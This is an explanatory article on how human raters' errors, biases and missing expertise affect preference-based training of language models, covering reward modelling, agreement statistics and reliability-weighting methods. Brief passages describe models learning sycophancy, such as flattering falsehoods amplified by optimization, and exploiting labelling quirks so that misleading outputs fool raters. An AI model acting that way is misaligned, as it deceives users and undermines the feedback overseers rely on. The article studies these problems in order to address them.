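# Errors, biases and limited expertise of human raters in preference-based AI training

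## How models are trained on human preferences, and where raters can fail

In preference-based training, people compare an AI language model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and usually after a round of imitation, in which it learns from answers that people wrote by hand. The best-known version of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use preference-based training because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

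The result therefore depends on the raters' judgments. A rater, meaning anyone who judges model outputs for training, may be tired, biased, fooled or lacking the necessary expertise, and the standard procedure has no step to detect this. Researchers disagree about how to respond. Some treat the errors as noise to model statistically, some question whether raters hold any preference at all, some want expert raters, and some would have AI judges and automatic checks do the rating instead.

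### From comparisons to a score

Much of the later work follows the template of InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to earn high scores on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, so nobody reads the answers. The method spread because it worked well. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than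 a hundred times larger.

Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison is a preference label, a record that a rater judged one response better than another. To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

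Here r(A) is the score, or reward, of response A, and σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, the chance is 50%. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater picks the response with the higher reward, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the formula also assumes that all raters share one underlying set of rewards, so it makes no difference who supplied a label.

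Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that this loss, averaged over all the labels, is as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response already scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. It does not depend on whether the chosen response was true or useful. A label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that confirms them, because the slope of the loss is steeper. In these examples, the slope is 0.73 for the contradicting label and 0.27 for the confirming one. The larger change helps when the label corrects a mistake in the scores, but does harm when the label itself is wrong.

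### Training against the score

The language model in training is the policy, written π: a distribution over possible responses y to a prompt x. Write π₀ for the policy before this stage. The usual objective is to find the π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalizes the new policy for drifting from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can move outside that range or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

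For each prompt, the objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the starting distribution by exp(β × reward), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. In practice, training algorithms only approximate the resulting distribution.

Because of the exponential, a rare answer can become common if the reward model scores it above the others. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's answers to a prompt contain a flattering falsehood, and that the reward model scores those answers one point above the rest, which all score the same. The share of answers containing the falsehood rises to 2.7% at β = 1 and to 60% at β = 5. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when a bias in raters' labels grows in this way.

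The symbol β is confusing because papers define it differently. Below, it means optimization pressure, as it does for Shapira and colleagues, so a larger β weakens the penalty on drift and pushes the policy harder toward high rewards. Rafailov and colleagues, like many others, use β for the inverse, the weight on the penalty, so a larger β in their work means a smaller update. Liu and colleagues call the penalty weight τ and mostly use β for the reliability of an individual rater.

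A developer can also use a reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-N, the developer draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so N controls drift from the starting model, as β does above. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the selected response beats a fresh draw from the starting model at most N/(N+1) of the time, because the fresh draw is as likely as any of the other N to score highest. They also show that the drift, measured by KL, is at most log N − (N−1)/N. For N = 16, the win rate is up to 94% and the drift is at most 1.84. A response wins by getting a higher score from the reward function, so a flaw in that function would not lower the win rate.

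Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the labels, without a separate reward model. To derive it, they solved the reweighting formula for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model.

### The raters and their task

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. It chose people who did well on a test of sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful outputs. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what those customers wanted. Today, according to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, mostly through vendors. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to throw away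 more of the data from early batches than from later ones. Ordinary users also act as raters when they choose between two chatbot answers or click a thumbs-up button. Outsiders know little beyond this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

The rater sees a prompt with two responses side by side and compares them on a scale, typically of five points: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better. Some projects use eight points, which rules out a tie. Developers often record only the winner for training and discard how strongly the rater preferred it. InstructGPT's raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gave harmful advice.

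The answer a rater chooses may still be wrong, because sometimes both answers are wrong and the rater can only pick the less bad one. The choice can also depend on the instructions. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when it collected InstructGPT's training labels, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful rater could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways under the two sets of instructions without making a mistake.

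### Six ways a label can go wrong

A bad label can come about in at least six ways:

- Random slip: a rater who means to pick A clicks on B.
- Shared bias: most raters lean toward the longer of two answers, even when the extra length adds nothing.
- Missing knowledge: a rater with no medical training compares two drug doses and picks the answer that reads better.
- No preference to report: a rater has to score a routine greeting and has no opinion about it.
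- Misled by the output: an invented citation makes a false answer look well researched, and a rater who could have checked it does not.
- Bad faith: a contractor clicks through the task without reading, or deliberately marks harmful answers as good.

All six problems look the same in the data, which record that one response beat another. Asking more people helps with some of them and makes others worse. If each of 101 raters independently picks the better answer 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding another hundred raters raises that error rate.

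Different rater failures are also hard to tell apart from the labels alone. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The sample is small, and some of the changed answers may have been shifts to "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, a label with about a four-in-ten chance of changing within three days is weak evidence. The repeat test alone cannot show whether a rater made a slip or never had a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest looking at the content as well. Wildly different ratings of a greeting point to a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who holds no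 opinion, because a greeting offers nothing to have an opinion about.

The effect of missing knowledge is also hard to isolate. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all the pairs, so expertise did not lead to one right answer, and some of the gap between the groups may reflect taste rather than the crowdworkers' lack of knowledge.

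When a rater is misled, the error starts in the model's output rather than in the rater's lack of knowledge, and training can make outputs more misleading. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, warned that its models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. Developers usually see only the symptoms of bad faith among raters. The *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* team discarded 151 of 972 judgments, but that figure combines incomplete records, failed attention checks and other odd behaviour, and an honest rater on a bad day can fail an attention check.

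Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) divide the problem differently. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, they reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and identified five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the rater. They point out that problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different repairs, which also applies to the six failures above. For example, better instructions help when a question is ambiguous, but not when the rater lacks the knowledge to answer it.

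### What agreement can and cannot show

Developers rarely have an answer key, so they mostly check label quality by measuring how often raters agree. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high. However, two raters choosing between two options by coin toss would agree half the time, and chance agreement can be much higher when one label is common. If two raters each mark 95% of responses "harmless" at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them.

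Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example with two obstetricians who classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. If InstructGPT's raters faced two-way choices with 50% chance agreement, their 72.6% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.45.

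Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but handles any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered scales where small disagreements should count less than large ones. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters and noise. If one rater scores everything a point too low, the absolute agreement version of the ICC counts this as disagreement, but the consistency version ignores it. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) treats a gap between the two versions as a sign of systematic error. This works only when the raters err differently. If they all reward length, the two versions match, and the bias looks like a real difference between the responses.

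All these statistics share that weakness. They measure reliability (whether a measurement repeats), but people often read them as measures of validity (whether it is correct). Harvey and colleagues stress that raters can agree because they all misread the question in the same way. One person's consistency also proves little. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so passes every repeat test while answering a different question from the one the developer asked.

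In one dataset, three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that each panel looks reliable on its own. One crowdworker's scores correlate with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, depending on the quality. But the two panels' average scores correlate with each other at only 0.006 to 0.072, so the crowdworkers were consistently measuring something different from what the experts measured. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the source article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they would be of little use to a developer choosing between systems.

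A developer relying on alpha after the experts' first round would have missed the problem and kept the crowdworkers, whose alpha was 0.49 against the experts' 0.41. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in a second round, but by then they could see each other's earlier scores, which may have made them converge for reasons unrelated to the truth. Narayanan adds that none of this proves the experts right. The panels worked under different procedures, and the cause of their disagreement remains unknown.

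Agreement with new raters also doesn't show that a reward model has learned good judgment. When Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, the models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The models had clearly learned something the contractors share, which could be good judgment or a blind spot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it, since a good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those people but not whether their judgments capture what the developer cares about.

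## The view that rater errors are noise that statistics can absorb

On this view, preference labels are like any other imperfect measurements, and a rater's mistake does little lasting harm if other raters do not repeat it. Each label is unreliable, but the errors are not systematic, so a developer with enough labels and a sensible model can recover the choices that raters would have made without mistakes. The standard procedure already relies on this. Ghafouri and colleagues say that RLHF assumes aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

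### What random slips do to the rewards

Suppose that careful raters would prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and that every label then has a 20% chance of flipping, whichever way it pointed. The share of labels favouring A becomes

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference means a reward gap of log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, and a 68% preference means a gap of log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The reward model understates the gap by almost half, but it still puts A ahead. More generally, a flip rate of ε turns a true preference of p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which is above 50% whenever p is, as long as ε is below one half.

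Best-of-N needs only the right order. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps, but halving every gap has the same effect as halving β, so the developer can compensate by raising β. This compensation is imperfect because flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, a 99% preference, with a true gap of 4.60, appears as a 79.4% preference with a gap of 1.35. No inferred gap can exceed 1.39 at that flip rate, so a clear winner and an overwhelming one look nearly the same.

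Noise also raises the cost of collecting data. The number of labels needed to detect a weak preference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. Compared with noise-free labeling, a 20% flip rate requires 2.8 times as many labels, and a 40% flip rate requires 25 times as many.

One way to spend that money is to ask several people about the same pair. If five independent raters are each right 73% of the time, the chance that at least three of them are right is

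10 × 0.73³ × 0.27² + 5 × 0.73⁴ × 0.27 + 0.73⁵ = 0.87

The other way is to collect one label each on many more pairs and rely on fitting the reward model to average out the errors. Liu and colleagues show why this can work for a simple reward model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. Fitting this model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, so labels on many similar pairs can outweigh a mistaken label on one of them.

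*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI forerunner of InstructGPT in which raters chose between summaries, came close to testing this view directly. OpenAI usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Where it had enough overlapping labels, taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with its own researchers from 72% to 77%. This is about the gain expected if errors were independent. If raters and researchers each picked the better summary 83% of the time, with independent errors, any two of them would agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three raters would agree with a researcher on 78%. If everyone had instead been perfect on easy pairs and guessed on hard ones, the majority vote would not have raised agreement. The researchers could still have shared a blind spot with the raters that this comparison would not detect.

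The same project found that labels raters gave with low confidence were less useful than the others but still better to include than to omit. Excluding workers with poor agreement rates did not help either.

### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic had selected workers mainly for the sophistication of their conversations with the model and did not filter them on label quality.

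Agreement rates in later datasets fall in much the same range. The crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed on 69.0% of pairs when judging helpfulness alone and 66.5% when judging safety alone, but on only 61.7% when giving one overall verdict. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. *HREF* (2024), which recruited native English speakers with degrees, reports average agreement of 67.0% across 11 kinds of task. The tasks and measures differ too much for a strict ranking, but there is no obvious improvement over time.

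Such figures can make raters look worse than they are. Two independent raters who are each right 73% of the time agree on only 61% of pairs, because they are both right on 53% and both wrong on 7%. So agreement in the low sixties is compatible with fairly good raters, provided that a right answer exists and their errors are independent.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much say as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rates without an answer key. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this approach to preference labels. It works as follows:

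1. Start with a guess at the right label for every pair, such as the majority vote.
2. For each rater, work out how often they answered "A", "B" or "tie" when the current guess was A, B or a tie.
3. Re-estimate the right label for every pair, using those error rates to weigh the votes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and that A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. The two weaker raters choose A and the strong one chooses B. The strong rater's vote multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each weaker vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which makes 2.25 for the two together. The final odds favour B by 4 to 1, although the majority chose A.

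The second step is weak because the method identifies good raters by how well they match the estimated consensus. A rater who is right where most others are wrong therefore gets a low reliability score.

Huang and colleagues tested this approach on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 raters. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29%. They dropped the ties, gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the other gains were also modest, and a few scores fell. The largest improvement came with SimPO, a variant of DPO, on a second dataset, HelpSteer2. The Llama model's score rose from 6.1% to 26.1%, which was still below the 36.9% it had scored before any of this training.

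HelpSteer2 does not record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each score in the record as a stand-in for the rater's identity. They argue that the positions differ systematically. But they saw gains without real identities, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from dropping pairs that raters disagreed on rather than from knowing which raters to trust.

The Dawid-Skene method needs several labels per item, which many developers do not buy. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this by estimating reliability while they train the language model itself. They assume that

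P(label) = c × (the model's predicted probability of that label) + (1 − c)/K

where K is the number of possible labels and c is the rater's reliability, from 0 for pure guessing to 1. Training adjusts the model and every rater's c together. If a rater's labels keep clashing with patterns that the model has learned from everyone else, that rater's c falls and their labels lose influence.

REALM raised accuracy at spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments from 84.7% to 92.4% when each comment had one label. With several labels per comment, it reached 93.5%, against 91.6% for Dawid-Skene and 84.9% for majority vote. But Ghiasvand and colleagues had built the pool from the 150 best and 150 worst raters, which exaggerates the differences that the method exploits. On another dataset, with trained raters of similar quality, REALM made practically no difference.

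REALM's tests used classification labels, and the method estimated reliability poorly when there were only two options, as there usually are in a preference comparison. On one two-choice quiz, it gave a rater who was right 90% of the time a reliability of 0.28, though it still ranked that rater above the less accurate ones.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, work with comparisons directly. They put the rater's reliability inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

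P(A preferred to B) = σ(c × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here c runs from 1 for a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model, through 0 for one who clicks at random, to −1 for one who consistently reverses the answers. On about 250,000 judgments of which of two photographed faces was older, the new method raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs, and the plain Bradley-Terry model coped with the remaining errors, which supports the noise view.

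Reversing the sign of every reward and every c leaves all the formula's predicted probabilities unchanged. The developer therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether raters are mostly right, or mostly wrong and the true ranking is the reverse, and has to assume one or the other. Differences in taste cause a further problem. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), two-way comparisons cannot reveal the mix of preferences among hidden types of rater, which requires rankings of three or more responses.

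### Adding noise on purpose

Shejole and colleagues also added fake workers to the face data. Some answered at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some gave reversed answers. As the fakes rose to 44% of the workforce, the methods that estimate reliability held up best, while the plain Bradley-Terry model got much worse. In a separate simulation, they spread rater reliability evenly between −1 and 1. The plain model did badly at every dataset size from 2,000 to 100,000 comparisons. The good and reversed raters cancelled each other out, so extra labels did not help a method that ignored who gave them.

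Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three raters for a set of multiple-choice quizzes. When one rater was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%, 37% of the labels were correct. Their largest model averaged 70.7% accuracy after training on clean labels, 47.1% after ordinary training on the noisy ones, and 64.4% with REALM. On the two-choice quiz, accuracy after ordinary training was 26.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because most of the labels were wrong. With two good raters and one bad one, accuracy across the quizzes averaged 63.9% with ordinary training and 67.2% with REALM.

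Ordinary training therefore tolerates a good deal of noise while most labels are correct, but can fail badly once half or more are wrong, as the condition that ε stay below one half would suggest. However, these experiments used face ages and quiz answers, which have known correct values. There is often no known correct choice between two chatbot answers, so the amount of damage may be different there.

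### Correcting the loss

If the developer knows the flip rate, there is no need to identify bad raters. The flips can go straight into the Bradley-Terry model:

P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) × σ(gap) + ε × σ(−gap)

With ε = 0.2, an observed preference of 68% leads back to σ(gap) = 0.80 and the original gap of 1.39. Another approach keeps the model and changes the loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

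This corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. For ε = 0.2, it is 1.33 times the usual loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. The subtraction widens the inferred gaps to offset the shrinkage that flips cause, but it can also overcorrect. On a single label, the corrected loss keeps falling as the reward model grows more confident, so the method needs contrary labels on similar pairs to limit the gap.

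Both corrections depend on a good estimate of ε. Suppose the developer assumes ε is 20% when it is actually 10%. The 80% preference appears as 74% in the labels, and the correction raises it to 90%, with a gap of 2.20. The corrected figure is 10 points too high, a larger error than the 6 points lost to the flips.

Changing the loss may not help much in practice. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that the variants with modified losses all scored below the original on average. They limit the conclusion to that family of models, and their comparison covers changes to the loss in general, not flip correction in particular.

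A single flip rate also treats every label as equally suspect. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead set c separately for each label, using an AI judge. The judge looks at the response the rater chose and estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias lay behind the choice. Then

c = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which c falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. A label with a high D has little effect on the reward model. Because D depends on the choice and not just the question, a rater who avoids a well-known trap keeps full influence.

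They tested this on thousands of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first piece of information. They generated three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. The model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed c, and 67.6% after training with c varying by label. With five biased labels for every correct one, varying c gave 53.5%.

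That large improvement depended on information from the AI judge as well as on statistics. Three quarters of the labels were wrong in the same direction, so no method that only counted them could have found the right answer. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores were backwards, and reversed them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, similarly adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is expected to match their real preferences, and reports reward models that put more weight on factual accuracy.

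### Cleaning the labels, and whether it is circular

Developers can also look for bad labels and remove or reverse them before training. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in Anthropic's 2022 preference data with the preferences of eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench, a public benchmark. On 7.1% of pairs, none of the eight models agreed with the human label, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater chose a reply that suggested asking the dog instead of one that suggested a bed and some toys.

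Yeh and colleagues then had three people re-label a sample of 160 pairs, and examined the cases where all eight reward models and most of the new raters rejected the original label. They judged 64% of these to be plain mistakes. The rest involved personal taste, different standards, two bad responses, or similar issues. So even among the most suspicious labels, about a third did not seem to be slips by a rater who knew the right answer. A model trained on their cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data 77% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge.

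The Skywork project worked on a far larger scale, with 40 million pairs from public datasets. People first verified a small set of labels under strict rules. AI judges then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had verified. The team trained a reward model on the human-verified labels alone and used it to help filter the rest, leaving about 26 million pairs. Reversing the labels on discarded pairs and adding those pairs back raised the best model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversal helps only if the labels were wrong more often than right, so the filter had found a large group of pairs with a flip rate above one half.

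In an earlier run, 12 million extra uncurated pairs produced no improvement over the starting model. This result is not evidence against the idea that human raters' errors average out with more data, because the team had reserved the pairs with human labels for the first stage.

Using reward models to clean preference data may be circular, because the models learn from earlier preference data and may only be checking one set of raters against another. Yeh and colleagues reply that a reward model trained on other data is less likely to have absorbed the errors in the dataset being examined. This is a good answer for random slips, since eight models trained on other data are unlikely to reproduce a misclick. It doesn't work for biases that raters share across datasets. If most raters everywhere favour longer answers, the reward models will too, and cleaning will keep the biased labels and flag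 the raters who didn't share the bias. A high benchmark score is not enough to show that a reward model can judge raters reliably. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising a reward model's RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve its results on other benchmarks.

Their own experiments suggest how to avoid this circularity. Cleaning by AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human cleaning improved it by 2.3. In another comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. People who followed the full procedure, which included using detailed guidelines, checking factual claims with search engines and running code to test it, added 3.2. Most of the benefit came from giving the checkers information that the original labels did not contain.

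### When the errors are independent

The assumption that raters' errors are independent is most believable for lapses of attention. Different people lapse at different moments, and if raters work alone and the software shuffles the order of the responses, little pushes their mistakes in the same direction. The assumption is also more believable when each rater would reach the same answer with more care. In the 2020 summarization project, researchers agreed on about 73% of pairs overall, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The higher agreement is consistent with researchers correcting careless mistakes, though discussion can also produce agreement through persuasion.

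Even when raters share no bias, majority voting improves accuracy less if some pairs are much harder than others. If raters are right 96% of the time on half the pairs and guess on the other half, their average accuracy is 73%. A majority of five such raters is right only about 75% of the time, compared with 87% if all pairs were equally hard, because adding more guesses doesn't improve accuracy on the hard pairs.

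Labels from the same sitting are not independent either. An InstructGPT rater who ranked nine responses produced 36 comparisons, but misjudging one response could corrupt all eight comparisons that involved it. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled such comparisons together as if they were separate data, so they had to process all the comparisons for a prompt as a group. The 36 labels therefore provide far less evidence than 36 independent labels would.

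The assumption is least plausible where the same feature of a response, such as its length or its agreement with the user, sways most raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that strong optimization can magnify even small errors in aggregation. Where a rater has no preference between two responses, these methods have no true label to recover.

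## The view that many labels do not record a stable preference

The noise view assumes that a careful rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is often false, and that developers should check it before deciding how to combine labels. Averaging a thousand answers recovers people's preferences only if they had preferences and the question measured them. Where one response is clearly better, Ghafouri and colleagues expect most people to have a stable preference and the usual methods to work reasonably well. They are concerned about harder judgments that matter a great deal in safety training, such as whether an answer about politics is neutral or whether a request is harmful.

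### Where the idea comes from

The argument draws on survey research and psychology. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined how Americans answered the same political questions over two and four years. On some issues, their answers changed so much that they looked almost random. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, so gradual changes of mind could not explain the pattern. Converse proposed that some people had a fixed opinion, while the rest had none and picked an answer each time. He later called such answers non-attitudes, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

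With two options, half of the people without an opinion will give the same answer twice by luck. So on Converse's model, if 10% of people change their answer, about 20% were guessing.

People can also form a preference only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviewed experiments on this, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets. One offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, and the other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Slovic argues that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

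Economists who tried to discredit preference reversals kept reproducing them. Two teams eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which ordinary labelling work mostly lacks.

People who rate chatbots can also be inconsistent. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk with four models, then score and rank them. A person's highest score and top rank went to the same model only 68.8% of the time.

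The wording of a question can also change which option people prefer. In an experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), most people preferred saving 200 lives for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When a second group read the same options described as deaths, most chose the gamble. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a related effect in preference-based AI training, where changes to the interface and to the raters' own training altered which sequences of actions they said they preferred, although the underlying reward stayed the same.

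### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types, each with its own warning signs and its own remedy:

| Type | Example | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A score for a routine greeting | Ask again later, and look for large swings where nobody would have a reason to care | Exclude it or give it less weight |
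| Constructed preference: the rater builds one on the spot | A score for a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity | Reword the item and see whether the score moves | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task goes wrong | A high score for a reply that just repeats the user's message | Look for illogical scores, and swap the order of the responses | Fix the task or screen the raters |
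| Genuine preference | A settled view on whether an AI should take political sides | It survives repeats and rewording, and fits the rater's other answers | Train on it, and allow for real disagreement |

For scores out of 100, they treat two scores within 15 points as consistent. For two-way choices, a rater who repeats their choice only about half the time is probably guessing.

A non-attitude and a constructed preference can produce the same pair of scores, in which case only the content can distinguish them. Constructed preferences can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer may reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. Repeat tests miss raters who consistently apply their own meaning of "helpful". Finding them requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to each item.

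### Identical responses with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues tested two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced PRISM, for which 1,500 people talked with chatbots and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software turned each position into a score from 1 to 100, which the rater could not see. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) created PluriHarms by having 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 user requests was, from 0 to 100.

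Ghafouri and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings, to find similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points. On this measure, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. PRISM participants rated several different responses to the same prompt, so a rater could reasonably give a good answer 90 and a bad one 40. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main PRISM analysis had identical responses. Those 136 were also just 19.9% of the 683 pairs examined, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 56.4%. The median probably comes from an appendix that reports 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent.

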